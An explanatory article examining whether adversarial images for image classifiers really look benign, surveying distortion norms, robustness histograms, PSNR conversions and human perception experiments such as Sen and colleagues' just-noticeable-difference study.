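# Do Adversarial Images Look Benign? Distortion Histograms, Perceptual Metrics, Human Tests and Automatic Detection

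## What it means for an adversarial image to look benign

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model err. Much of the research concerns photographs and image classifiers, programs that label a picture as, say, a "panda" or a "stop sign". A typical demonstration shows two photographs of a panda that look the same. The classifier labels the first correctly but calls the second a gibbon, because somebody has changed the second picture's pixel values by tiny amounts chosen to cause that error.

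Descriptions of adversarial images usually add that a person would notice nothing. That phrase covers at least five different claims. Whether it also implies that software has little hope of detecting the images depends on which claim is meant.

### Images, perturbations and their size

A computer stores an image as a list of whole numbers, normally between 0 (dark) and 255 (bright). A grey image needs one number per pixel, and a colour image needs three, for red, green and blue. Each handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard test collection, is a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 numbers. A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one label from a fixed set.

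Call the original image x and the altered one x′. The perturbation is the difference between them, δ = x′ − x, taken number by number. Its size under some stated measure is the distortion, and the usual measures are the Lp norms:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2 this is ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows without limit, the largest single change swamps the rest, so L-infinity is simply that largest change. L0, by convention, counts how many numbers changed at all. Take a grey image of four pixels, all at level 100, and alter it in two ways:

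| Altered image | Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102, 98, 102, 98 | +2, −2, +2, −2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 100, 100, 104, 100 | 0, 0, +4, 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The two changes have the same Euclidean length, but the first is four times as large as the second in L0 and half as large in L-infinity. These measurements don't determine which change would be easier to see.

The budget, written ε, is the largest distortion the attacker may use. The attacker looks within this budget for the perturbation that pushes the model's output furthest from the correct label. Papers often rescale pixel values from the 0 to 255 range to run from 0 to 1, so an L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8 of the original levels. What counts as a small distortion is subjective. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes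 a survey whose instructions used an image at 8/255 as the example of a highly perturbed one. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacking models that handle both images and text, uses 8 levels as its lower setting and 16 as its higher one.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation of why such small changes are enough. Suppose part of a model computes a weighted sum of the n numbers in the image, and the weights have average magnitude m. If every number changes by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum rises by ε × m × n. No single number changes by more than ε, but the effect on the sum grows with n. For the 299-by-299 photograph, shifting each number by one level in this way raises the sum by 268,203 times m. Their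 attack, the fast gradient sign method, applies the same idea to a whole network. It shifts each number by ε in whichever direction increases the model's error.

### Where the claim of invisibility came from

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the perturbation of smallest Euclidean length that would make a network return a chosen wrong label, and found one for every image they tried. They called these perturbations "imperceptible" in one place and "hardly perceptible" in another. As support, they gave an average distortion and a set of randomly chosen image pairs that readers could inspect. That was reasonable for a paper about networks, but it is weak evidence about what people can see.

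Goodfellow and colleagues added an argument based on the file format. An image with 8 bits per value discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to differences below that precision. Their photographic example used ε = 0.007, which they equated with the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network's rescaling. For MNIST digits, however, they used ε = 0.25, about 64 levels out of 255. A change that large is visible, and they defended it by saying that people can still read the digits without difficulty, not that the images look unchanged.

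The stronger wording is still in use. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens by saying that the original and altered inputs can look identical to the human eye. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured their attacks with pixel norms. Of those 27, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, half used them because earlier papers had, and the rest gave no justification.

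### Five things "looks benign" can mean

A benign image is one that nobody has altered to mislead a model. To say that an adversarial image looks benign can mean any of these:

- (a) Indistinguishable: nobody can tell the altered image from its original when the two are side by side.
- (b) Unsuspected: nobody who sees the altered image alone suspects that someone has altered it.
- (c) Natural: the image looks like an ordinary picture, although it visibly differs from the original.
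- (d) Same label: people still give it the label they gave the original.
- (e) Undetectable: software cannot tell it from benign images.

Earlier papers have drawn some of these distinctions. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between attackers who need a change no human can detect, attackers who only need to preserve the content, and attackers who may submit anything that passes for a real input. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) includes two of the distinctions in a formal definition, which requires that people give the altered image the same label as before and, separately, that their average rating of how modified it looks stay within a set tolerance of the rating for real images.

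Whether an altered image is indistinguishable from the original and whether it goes unsuspected are separate questions that need different experiments. To test indistinguishability, viewers need to see the original too. *IAP* (2025), which describes an attack confined to a small patch of the image, showed pairs of altered and clean images to 28 people with machine-learning backgrounds. They picked out the altered image in 4.2% of the IAP pairs and in 94.5% of the pairs from a comparison method. To test whether an image goes unsuspected, viewers need to see one image at a time. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks* used 50 images, half of them altered, and told participants to look for perturbations. Participants flagged 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16 and 27.4% at a budget of 8.

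A detection rate such as 27.4% means little without the false-alarm rate. The detection rate is the share of altered images that a person or program flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of benign images flagged by mistake. Flagging every image gives a detection rate of 100%, but also a false-alarm rate of 100%. People who flag a quarter of the altered images and a quarter of the benign ones are doing no better than guessing.

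Automatic detectors also need to be judged by both the share of adversarial images they flag and the share of real images they flag. Fazlija and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, rate pictures from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". It gave negative ratings to 94.7% of the images from one recolouring attack but only 29.5% of those from another attack, AdvPP. It failed to give 4.2% of the real images a positive rating. So a claim that adversarial images are undetectable may be true for one attack and badly wrong for another, even with the same program and setting.

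### Four awkward cases

Suppose an attacker adds barely visible grain to a photograph with a large, even sky. The grain shows when the image is next to the original, so the two are not indistinguishable. When the image is viewed alone, the grain may pass for noise from a cheap camera. The same grain over gravel might escape notice even in a side-by-side comparison. More generally, Gilmer and colleagues note that images at the same Euclidean distance from a reference can vary widely in how different they look from it. They add that whether an observer notices a change depends on how much time the observer has and whether there is any motive to look.

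The recoloured wall comes from a real attack, *ColorFool* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019). It is based on the idea that walls and curtains can be almost any colour and still look natural, whereas people react to odd colours in skin, sky, plants and water. The attack leaves people unchanged, keeps sky, plants and water within natural colour ranges, and freely changes the colour of everything else while holding lightness fixed. The pixel distortion can be enormous, and the change is obvious next to the original, but a viewer who has only the new picture just sees a room with a green wall.

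*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) introduced cAdv, an attack that uses a colouring network to make large changes intended to look natural to people. Fazlija and colleagues showed cAdv images to 61 people, who rated them on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The images averaged −1.67, against 0.92 for real photographs, and none of the six attacks in the study came within the tolerance of 0.2 points. An attack designed to produce natural colours can therefore still produce images that people rate as far less real than photographs. The result doesn't show that plausible recolouring is impossible, because the study used a classifier trained to resist attack, which probably forced heavier recolouring than the original paper needed.

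An adversarial change can be visible and still look benign. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports that black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a classifier return the attackers' chosen label in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. Anyone can see the stickers, and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) lists the visibility of earlier physical attacks as one of their drawbacks. But drivers still recognize the stop sign, and a sign with stickers on it doesn't look unnatural.

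An adversarial image can look benign to a person and still be easy for a program to detect. MNIST digits are centered on a black background, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) points out that the border pixels are nearly always zero in untouched digits, while typical attacks leave small positive values there. Suppose a border pixel is zero in every benign image and an attack raises it by one gray level, from 0 to 1. No person will see the change, but a program that checks whether the pixel is zero will flag the image every time, with no false alarms.

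The five claims apply to the cases as follows. "Can" means the claim may hold if the attacker does the job well, and "open" means the description of the case doesn't settle whether the claim holds.

| Case | Indistinguishable | Unsuspected | Natural though different | Same label | Undetectable by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible grain on an even sky | no | can | can | yes | open |
| Plausibly recoloured wall | no | can | can | yes | can |
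| Stickers on a stop sign | no | no | can | yes | open |
| One level on an always-zero pixel | yes | yes | no (nothing visible) | yes | no |

How visible a change is to people doesn't determine how easily software can detect it. Turning a wall green is an obvious change, but a benign photograph of a green wall might have the same pixel values, so software may have nothing to detect. A change to a single pixel is invisible to people but easy for software to detect.

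People keep the original label in all four cases, but they may not do so for every adversarial image. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the perturbations that several networks produced for the same image and found frog-shaped features in one of the averages. A strong enough perturbation might therefore change what people see as well as the model's output.

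Which claim matters depends on the attacker's goal. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match past an automatic copyright filter needs viewers to recognise the match, but those viewers will tolerate odd cropping. Someone in disguise who has to pass both a face-recognition camera and a guard needs to avoid suspicion, but the guard has no original to compare him with. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would strictly need an indistinguishable change, but found no compelling example. They also observed that knocking over a stop sign is easier than designing stickers for it and works every time.

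### The argument under test

With the claims separated, the reasoning that leads from small pixel changes to hopeless detection comes apart into four premises:

1. The measured change in an adversarial image is small.
2. A small measured change is invisible.
3. An invisible change passes human inspection.
4. What passes human inspection cannot be detected reliably by software.

If all four hold, software cannot reliably detect adversarial images. This argument is a reconstruction, but its parts are easy to find in the literature. Sen and colleagues write that perturbations are usually kept small to get past an "inspector", somebody who screens out suspicious images before they reach the classifier. Carlini and Wagner are careful in moving from small to invisible, writing that images with small distortion will "likely appear visually similar". *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*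 (2016) is even more careful. It uses the three common norms but states that no distance metric measures human perceptual similarity perfectly.

The premises are not equally open to doubt. Whether the change is small can be calculated once a norm and a threshold are chosen. Whether a small change is invisible depends on just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes that observers report seeing. An invisible change passes inspection almost by definition, because an image that nobody can tell from its original should arouse suspicion exactly as often as the original does. This last premise can still fail if the inspector can zoom in or raise the contrast and the people in the side-by-side test could not.

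The last premise is the strangest because it uses a fact about human vision to predict what a program can compute from exact pixel values. It is false as a universal statement, since the always-zero pixel is a counterexample. But Carlini and Wagner note that an attacker who knows about the border pixels can leave them unchanged, so a weaker version of the premise may hold for attackers who take the detector into account.

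The following sections test the premises in order. If a premise is false, the conclusion could still be true, but this argument would not support it. For example, without testing human vision, Carlini and Wagner built attacks against ten detection methods and concluded that adversarial examples are much harder to detect than people had thought.

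## What distortion averages and histograms show

The first of the four premises, that the measured change is small, can be checked without human observers. A researcher attacks a set of test images, measures each perturbation and reports the average. But that average depends on what the attack was built to do, which images the researcher counts, and which units they use.

### From one image to a test set

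The researcher runs the attack only on the labelled test images that the classifier gets right, since the others need no attack. The researcher then computes the norm of each successful perturbation and averages these norms.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines a classifier's robustness as the mean distance from an image to the nearest point where the classifier's label changes. The paper contrasts this average with the margin of a support vector machine (an older kind of classifier), which is the smallest such distance among the training images. The margin describes only the most fragile image, which the average can hide.

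Suppose the smallest L-infinity changes that make a classifier misclassify five images are 0, 1, 1, 3 and 10 levels, where 0 marks an image it already gets wrong. The mean is 3. A second classifier that needs a change of 3 levels on every image has the same mean, but when an attacker is limited to 2 levels, the first classifier misclassifies three of the five images and the second misclassifies none.

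A distortion histogram, which counts how many images fall into each range of distortion, distinguishes the two classifiers. It also shows any badly altered images in the tail, which matter if somebody inspects the images. An attacker who submits 1,000 images with a tiny average distortion may still be caught if 20 of them are visibly damaged. Plotting a separate histogram for each class can also show differences between classes. For example, if ships need a change of 1 level and frogs need 5, a pooled mean of 3 is inaccurate for both.

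When a paper can report only one number for distortion, the median is often a better choice than the mean. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) report medians in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* because their distortions are strongly skewed and a few extreme images would dominate a mean.

### Attacks that minimise the change and attacks that spend a budget

Some attacks look for the smallest change that works. The one that Carlini and Wagner use minimises

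‖δ‖₂² + c × ℓ(x + δ)

where ℓ is a penalty that bottoms out once the network returns the wrong label the attacker chose. A binary search sets the constant c. If c is too small, the label doesn't change, and if it is too large, the perturbation ends up bigger than necessary. The final distortion differs from image to image, so a histogram of it carries real information about the classifier.

Other attacks take a budget ε and try to cause an error within it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly steps in a direction that increases the model's error, and moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. This procedure doesn't favor smaller changes. Under L-infinity, the distortion equals ε as soon as one value out of thousands reaches the limit, and the fast gradient sign method moves nearly every value to the limit. The L-infinity histogram for such an attack is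 therefore one tall bar at ε, which shows little besides the researcher's choice of ε. The informative result is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, preferably at many values of ε.

The average distortion also depends on what the attacker needs to achieve. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack had a mean L2 distortion of 2.05 with full access to the network. When they built the images on a substitute network and the images also had to fool a second network, the mean rose to 5.1. A mean measured with full access can therefore understate how much an attacker without that access has to change an image.

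### The cumulative histogram is an error curve

For an image x with correct label y, let m(x) be the distance to the nearest image that the classifier labels as something other than y. If the classifier already gets x wrong, m(x) = 0. An attacker with budget ε can cause an error on x exactly when some wrongly labelled image lies within ε of it, which is to say when m(x) ≤ ε. So under the best possible attack,

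error rate at budget ε = share of images with m(x) ≤ ε

The right-hand side is the cumulative histogram of the minimum distortions. At ε = 0 it equals the classifier's ordinary error rate, and it never falls as ε grows. For the five images above, it is 20% at 0 levels, 60% at 1, 80% at 3 and 100% at 10. The mean is the area above this curve, 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3. Many different curves have the same area above them, so the mean does not determine the histogram.

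*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed plotting this function of ε instead of quoting its value at a single point. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, then used such curves to compare five versions of a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. They give the error rates at L-infinity budgets of 1, 4 and 8 levels. Subtracting each rate from the next turns them into a coarse histogram:

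| L-infinity change needed, in levels | Standard training | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Maximum margin plus adversarial training | Maximum margin for two norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 60% | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| More than 1, up to 4 | 39% | 30% | 14% | 21% | 20% |
| More than 4, up to 8 | 1% | 24% | 16% | 21% | 17% |
| More than 8, or none found | 0% | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

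A network can fail on many images at very small distortions and still withstand large distortions on many others. With the robust loss, a training objective that penalises errors on nearby images, 43% of images fail within a single level, yet 27% survive at 8 levels. The ranking of methods also depends on the distortion budget. Adversarial training, which trains on attacked images, has the lowest error at 1 level and the highest of the four protected networks at 8. When results are reported for only one budget, the choice of budget can therefore determine which method looks best. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences gave results for only one budget.

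The shape of the curve can also show that training was tuned to the test. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, the curves change slope at about the budget used in training. Risse and colleagues suggest that training may have moved many images just past the threshold, which lowers the error at that budget without making the classifier much better in general.

*Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) plots histograms of robustness radii, the distances within which a network's label cannot change, and tests whether they follow a normal distribution. Of the networks tested, 25 passed and 9 failed. A pass means only that the test found no clear departure from normality. One MNIST network failed although its histogram looks normal, so judging the shape by eye is risky.

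### Attacks give only upper bounds

For large networks, computing m(x) exactly is very slow and perhaps infeasible. A successful attack finds a wrongly labelled image but may miss a closer one, so the distance to the image it finds is an upper bound on m(x). An attack that fails gives no bound. Every image counted at a budget of ε is vulnerable at ε, but others may be vulnerable too, so the measured error curve lies on or below the true one.

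Producing close adversarial examples is enough to establish the first premise, that they exist. But a low curve does not show that a defence is strong, because the attack may just have searched badly.

The L1 study contains a clear case of a bad search. Shirian and colleagues gave three attacks a fixed budget in the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values, and then added a cap on how far any single value could move. They used 800 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, and attacked a widely used type of network with no special protection. One attack, APGD-L1, succeeded on 63.5% of the photographs without the cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32 levels. Every capped perturbation was also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped attack missed at least 122 photographs that it could have turned into adversarial examples.

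### Converting between units

Many papers report the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, instead of a norm:

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(peak / RMS)

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares the peak with the root-mean-square (RMS) change. The peak is the full pixel range, which is 255 levels, or 1 on the rescaled range. The RMS change is the L2 norm of the change divided by the square root of the number of values. PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher figure means a smaller change. Halving every change adds about 6 dB.

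If every value changes by 8 levels, the RMS is 8 at any resolution, and the PSNR is 20 × log₁₀(255/8), or about 30.1 dB. But the L2 norm depends on resolution. On the 0 to 1 scale, it is (8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74 for a 32-by-32 colour image and (8/255) × √150,528 ≈ 12.2 for a 224-by-224 colour image. So an L2 distortion of 2 is a large change to a CIFAR-10 image but a small one to a larger photograph.

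*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) works out a consequence of this growth with resolution for an artificial classifier that only checks whether an image's average brightness is above one half. On images of pure random noise with n values, an L-infinity attacker who can change each value by up to ε can flip the classifier's decision for at least 1 − 1/(4nε²) of the images. With ε = 8/255, that is at least 91.7% of images with 3,072 values and at least 99.8% of images with 150,528.

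Carlini and Wagner's average distortions need converting to be interpretable, but their paper doesn't state its pixel scale. The scale can't be 0 to 255, because an MNIST average of 3.81 would then mean a change of about a seventh of a level per pixel. That is too small to notice, yet they say people begin to notice changes at that distortion. The figures below assume a pixel range of length 1. A range of length 2, such as −1 to 1, would halve the changes in levels and add 6 dB to the PSNR.

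| Images and network | Mean L2 | RMS change per value, in levels | PSNR at that L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 0.169 | 0.78 | 50.3 dB |
| CIFAR-10, detector reading the network's inner layers | 0.227 | 1.04 | 47.8 dB |
| CIFAR-10, detector using random dropout | 1.1 | 5.1 | 34.0 dB |
| MNIST, no defence | 2.05 | 18.7 | 22.7 dB |
| MNIST, detector using density estimates | 3.81 | 34.7 | 17.3 dB |

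The first premise clearly holds for the first two rows. It is doubtful for MNIST, where the typical change is almost 19 levels even without a defence. Carlini and Wagner call the CIFAR-10 images with a distortion of 1.1 "entirely imperceptible", but they support this with a figure of sample images rather than a test with viewers.

Saving an image can erase or enlarge an RMS change below one level, because an ordinary image file stores whole levels. If the original value is 100, an altered value of 100.4 rounds to 100 and the change disappears, while 100.78 rounds to 101 and the change grows. A perturbation that moves every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.4 levels has an L2 norm of 0.087, and rounding removes it completely. If every value moves by 0.78 levels instead, rounding raises the L2 norm from 0.169 to 0.217. Real perturbations are uneven, so rounding removes some parts and enlarges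 others, and the rounded image may no longer fool the classifier. Researchers who report such small distortions should round the image, then retest it and remeasure the distortion.

PSNR can also simply restate the attack's budget. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2022) lists image-quality scores for several attacks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a version of the collection with 100 classes. Two attacks with an L2 budget of 0.5 both have a PSNR of 40.8943 dB on both datasets. The formula gives 40.89 dB for any perturbation of length 0.5 on an image of that size, so these scores do not depend on how the attacks distributed the change across the picture. The paper's two L-infinity attacks had a budget of 0.03 and scored 31.2 and 30.8 dB. Moving every value by the full 0.03 would give 30.5 dB, so these attacks moved most values by the full amount or close to it.

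### Which images enter the comparison

Tran and colleagues measure quality only on images that the network first classified correctly and then misclassified after the attack. This can reverse a ranking of attacks. Suppose attack A succeeds on 50 easy images with an average distortion of 1, while attack B succeeds on the same 50 with an average of 0.9 and on 50 harder ones with an average of 3. B's overall average is 1.95, almost twice A's, even though B distorted the shared images less.

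In *Multiple Perturbation Attack*, a PGD attack with an L1 budget caused errors on about 207 of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the new attack on about 575. The new attack has the higher average PSNR, 32.4 dB against 31.6, but the two averages cover very different sets of images. The new attack also stops as soon as it succeeds, whereas the two L2 attacks evidently used their whole budget, since their PSNR is so close to the value that budget implies. Stopping early may explain part of any advantage in image quality over the L2 attacks.

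Shirian and colleagues deal with the problem by taking 766 ImageNet photographs and comparing each capped attack with its uncapped version only on those where both succeeded. They scored the images with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images are, where lower means closer. For an attack called SLIDE, the median score over all successes fell from 0.00975 without the cap to 0.00725 with a cap of 8 levels, a drop of 0.0025. The median drop within pairs was 0.0019. The changing set of images may not explain the whole gap between these two drops, because a median of differences need not equal a difference of medians. The paired result still shows that the capped attack did not score better only because it had failed on the harder photographs. Shirian and colleagues add that a lower score does not show that people fail to see the change.

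They also checked whether the capped attacks just changed less in total. For each successful capped attack, they reran the uncapped attack on the same photograph with the same L1 total. For APGD-L1 on ImageNet, the median largest change was about 117 levels without the cap and 4 levels with it. They also computed an effective number of changed values, ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂², which equals k when k values change by the same amount. The cap raised its median from 215 to 1,770. A histogram of L1 distortion would look the same for both sets of images, although the uncapped attack made a few large changes and the capped attack made many small ones.

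Selection can also bias the sample pictures. Tran and colleagues illustrate their attack with the first three test images on which all the attacks succeeded. A fixed rule like this is better than hand-picking, but it tends to select images that are easy to attack, which may need less alteration than most. A random draw from all the attempts, with the distortion printed under each picture, would be more convincing. Some papers also print the perturbation alone, magnified so that readers can see its structure. Shirian and colleagues magnify theirs 16 times in one figure and warn that the figure doesn't show how the perturbation really looks.

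### Comparison with compression, blur and noise

Even a correct distortion figure has no natural point of comparison. One way to judge a perturbation is to compare its distortion with that caused by compression or slight blurring, which people see in photographs every day.

Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) make this comparison in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*. The detectors they attack pass an image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and flag the image as AI-generated if the rebuilt copy is very close to the original. The attacks alter a generated image so that the autoencoder rebuilds it badly and the image passes for a photograph. One attack disturbs the compressed representation, and the other directly increases the difference between the image and its copy.

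The researchers plotted detection performance against image quality for both attacks and for JPEG compression, blur and random noise. Performance was the probability that the detector ranks a random generated image as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance. At a budget of 3 levels, both attacks pushed it down to about 0.5 or below. The attacks differed clearly in mean LPIPS, which was about 0.24 for the attack on the compressed representation and 0.38 for the direct one. They barely differed on SSIM, a similarity score whose maximum is 1, where both stayed around 0.96.

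Demchenko and colleagues conclude that, for a given LPIPS, their attacks generally harm the detector more than ordinary damage does. This is good evidence that the perturbations are efficient, since random noise of similar size would not have fooled the detectors as well. The evidence that they look ordinary is weaker. JPEG compression had lower LPIPS values than the attacks, even though the researchers say it left significant artifacts. The comparison also uses mean scores, so it doesn't show how bad the worst images were, and nobody asked viewers whether they would mistake an attacked picture for a compressed one.

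## Why equal pixel distances are not equally visible

The second premise is that a small measured change is invisible. An Lp norm supports this only if there is a distance below which people notice nothing, however the attacker changes the pixels within it. But the norm depends only on the sizes of the changes, not on how they are arranged, what part of the picture they fall on, or how far away the viewer sits.

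### The just-noticeable difference

The just-noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest change that an observer reports seeing under stated viewing conditions. Researchers can measure it by adjustment, in which the observer increases the change until it becomes visible. The result depends partly on how sure the observer wants to be before stopping. In a two-alternative forced-choice test, the observer sees the original and the altered image in random order and has to pick the altered one. An observer who sees no difference will still be right half the time, so researchers often set the JND at the change that produces 75% correct answers.

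Observers can therefore still see a change at the JND some of the time. An observer who spots the change on half the trials and guesses on the rest will be correct on 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% of them.

### Fineness, colour, brightness and distance

Vision researchers often test sensitivity with faint stripes on a plain background. The contrast of the stripes is how much they vary relative to the background, and sensitivity is 1 divided by the lowest contrast that people can detect. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) combines measurements from 18 studies into one formula for this sensitivity. Its inputs are the fineness, flicker rate, colour and area of the pattern, the brightness and colour of the background, and the angle between the pattern and the point of gaze. Sensitivity also depends on age, glare and the orientation of the stripes, which the formula does not include.

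Researchers measure a pattern's fineness in cycles per degree, where a cycle is one light stripe plus one dark stripe and a degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length. Human sensitivity peaks between 2 and 4 cycles per degree, according to *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The eye's optics limit sensitivity to finer patterns, and interactions between neighbouring nerve cells reduce it for coarser ones.

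Suppose an attacker raises and lowers alternate stripes of an image by 4 levels. On a typical modern monitor, which shows about 60 pixels per degree of visual angle, stripes one pixel wide have a frequency of 30 cycles per degree, and stripes ten pixels wide have a frequency of 3. Every value changes by 4 levels either way, so every Lp norm is the same. But the wide stripes are easier to see, because human sensitivity peaks near 3 cycles per degree and is much lower at 30. Enlarging the image tenfold on screen makes the narrow stripes just as visible, without changing the file or its distortion.

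The norms also treat the red, green and blue values alike. *Population receptive field (pRF) measurements of chromatic responses in human visual cortex* reports thresholds for five people. Their sensitivity to brightness patterns peaked at 2 cycles per degree, while their sensitivity to patterns that varied only in colour fell as the stripes got finer. They were also less sensitive to patterns 8 degrees from the point of gaze than to those 2 degrees from it.

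The display matters because sensitivity rises with brightness in dim light and levels off in bright light. Cai and colleagues point out that rounding an image to 8 bits often causes errors larger than human detection thresholds, so even a change of one level may be visible. How fine a pattern is matters less once it is well above the detection threshold, because patterns of equal contrast then look about equally strong.

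### How texture hides a change

A busy background can hide a pattern that would be visible on a plain one. This effect, called contrast masking, explains why grain that shows in a clear sky can disappear over gravel.

In *Local masking in natural images*, Alam, Vilankar and colleagues (2014) measured how well different parts of 30 photographs hide a faint pattern. They divided each photograph into patches 1.9 degrees wide, added a faint striped target to one patch at a time, and asked observers to pick the altered version out of three. This gave them a map of detection thresholds for each photograph. Thresholds varied with the sharpness, texture, complexity and brightness of the patch, but no simple measurement predicted them very well. Sharpness had a correlation of 0.7 with the thresholds, and none of the others exceeded 0.52. A model of contrast gain control, in which surrounding activity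 reduces the response to a pattern, reached an average correlation of 0.79.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) includes a score for adversarial images that accounts for masking. It divides the change at each pixel by the standard deviation of the pixel values around it, then adds up the results. A change of 4 levels adds 2 to the total where the surrounding standard deviation is 2, but only 0.1 where it is 40. The framework also measures imperceptibility by average Lp distortion, which can rank two images in the opposite order.

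Local variation is still only a rough guide to visibility. Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), in *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision*, list as a standard fact of vision that a texture masks patterns similar to itself. *Spatial structure, phase, and the contrast of natural images* found the reverse with targets blended into photographs, where observers were most sensitive to targets that resembled the background. Its explanation is that when the light and dark parts of target and background line up, they reinforce each other and raise the local contrast. Moving the target's light and dark bands relative to the background (shifting its phase) could make the same target easy to see or impossible to detect, yet such a shift barely affects the norm of an added pattern.

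### A test of every p-norm at once

Sen and colleagues tested the norms directly with an adjustment experiment. They used three photographs common in adversarial research, a panda, a macaw and a cat, each resized to 299 by 299 pixels. For each photograph they fixed ten directions of change. Eight directions changed a chosen set of values by equal amounts, raising those originally below 128 and lowering the others. These sets ranged from the red value of one pixel to all 268,203 values in the image, and their shapes included scattered dots, rectangles and the animal's eyes. The other two directions came from fast gradient sign method and PGD attacks on the Inception V3 network.

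Participants pressed one key to strengthen the change and another to weaken it, and submitted the image when it became just noticeably different from the original. In the eight regular directions, each step moved the chosen values by one level, up to 128. Participants who still saw no difference at 128 could give up, and many did when only one red value changed. Besides the 30 real trials, there were 4 attention checks in which heavy noise appeared suddenly at step 20. Of the 68 participants, 42 stopped between steps 18 and 22 on every check, and the analysis uses only their answers.

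The reasoning runs as follows. Suppose some p-norm matches human perception. Then each photograph has a threshold r, and people notice a change exactly when its norm is at least r. The threshold may differ between photographs, but all the just-noticeable versions of one photograph must lie at the same distance from it. They did not:

| Norm | Photograph | Median distance when just noticeable | Median distance in another direction |
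|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Panda | 8,928 (96 scattered pixels, all colours) | 1,068,581 (fast gradient sign method) |
| L2 | Macaw | 1,049 (PGD) | 4,402 (all values) |
| L-infinity | Cat | 12 (rectangle of 101 by 101 pixels) | 35 (rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels) |

L0 also fails as a measure of visibility. If it worked, changing a given number of values would be either always or never noticeable, but participants' answers depended on how far those values moved.

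This still leaves every other p. To exclude them together, Sen and colleagues compared changes that affect the same number of values. If s values each move by a levels, the norm is

(s × aᵖ)^(1/p) = a × s^(1/p)

When two such changes alter the same number of values, s, their norms are equal only if the size of the change, a, is also equal, whatever p is. On the cat photograph, one direction altered 288 scattered red values and another altered 288 red values around the eyes. Participants needed a median change of 62 levels to notice the scattered dots but only 37 to notice the change to the eyes, and no choice of p can account for this difference. If the true thresholds were the same, a difference this large between the two sets of answers would occur with a probability of about 1 in 100,000.

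Pixel distance also failed to account for colour. On the panda image, participants noticed changes to 288 scattered red values at a median of 57.5 levels. When the 288 values were instead the red, green and blue of 96 pixels, the median was 31. In a third result, changing more values made the change harder to see. Participants noticed a change to the central rectangle of the panda image at a median of 6 levels, but a change to the whole image only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suggest that the edge of the rectangle stood out against the black and white fur.

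Three alternatives to the p-norms did no better. The structural similarity index (SSIM) gave significantly different scores to panda images altered by a just-noticeable amount in different directions. Earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution of values into another, did the same for the cat. The third measure was the distance between the original and altered images' 2,048 values in Inception V3's last hidden layer. For the macaw, the median distance at the JND was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for PGD. This gap makes sense because PGD looks for changes that strongly affect the network, and people may not be sensitive to those changes.

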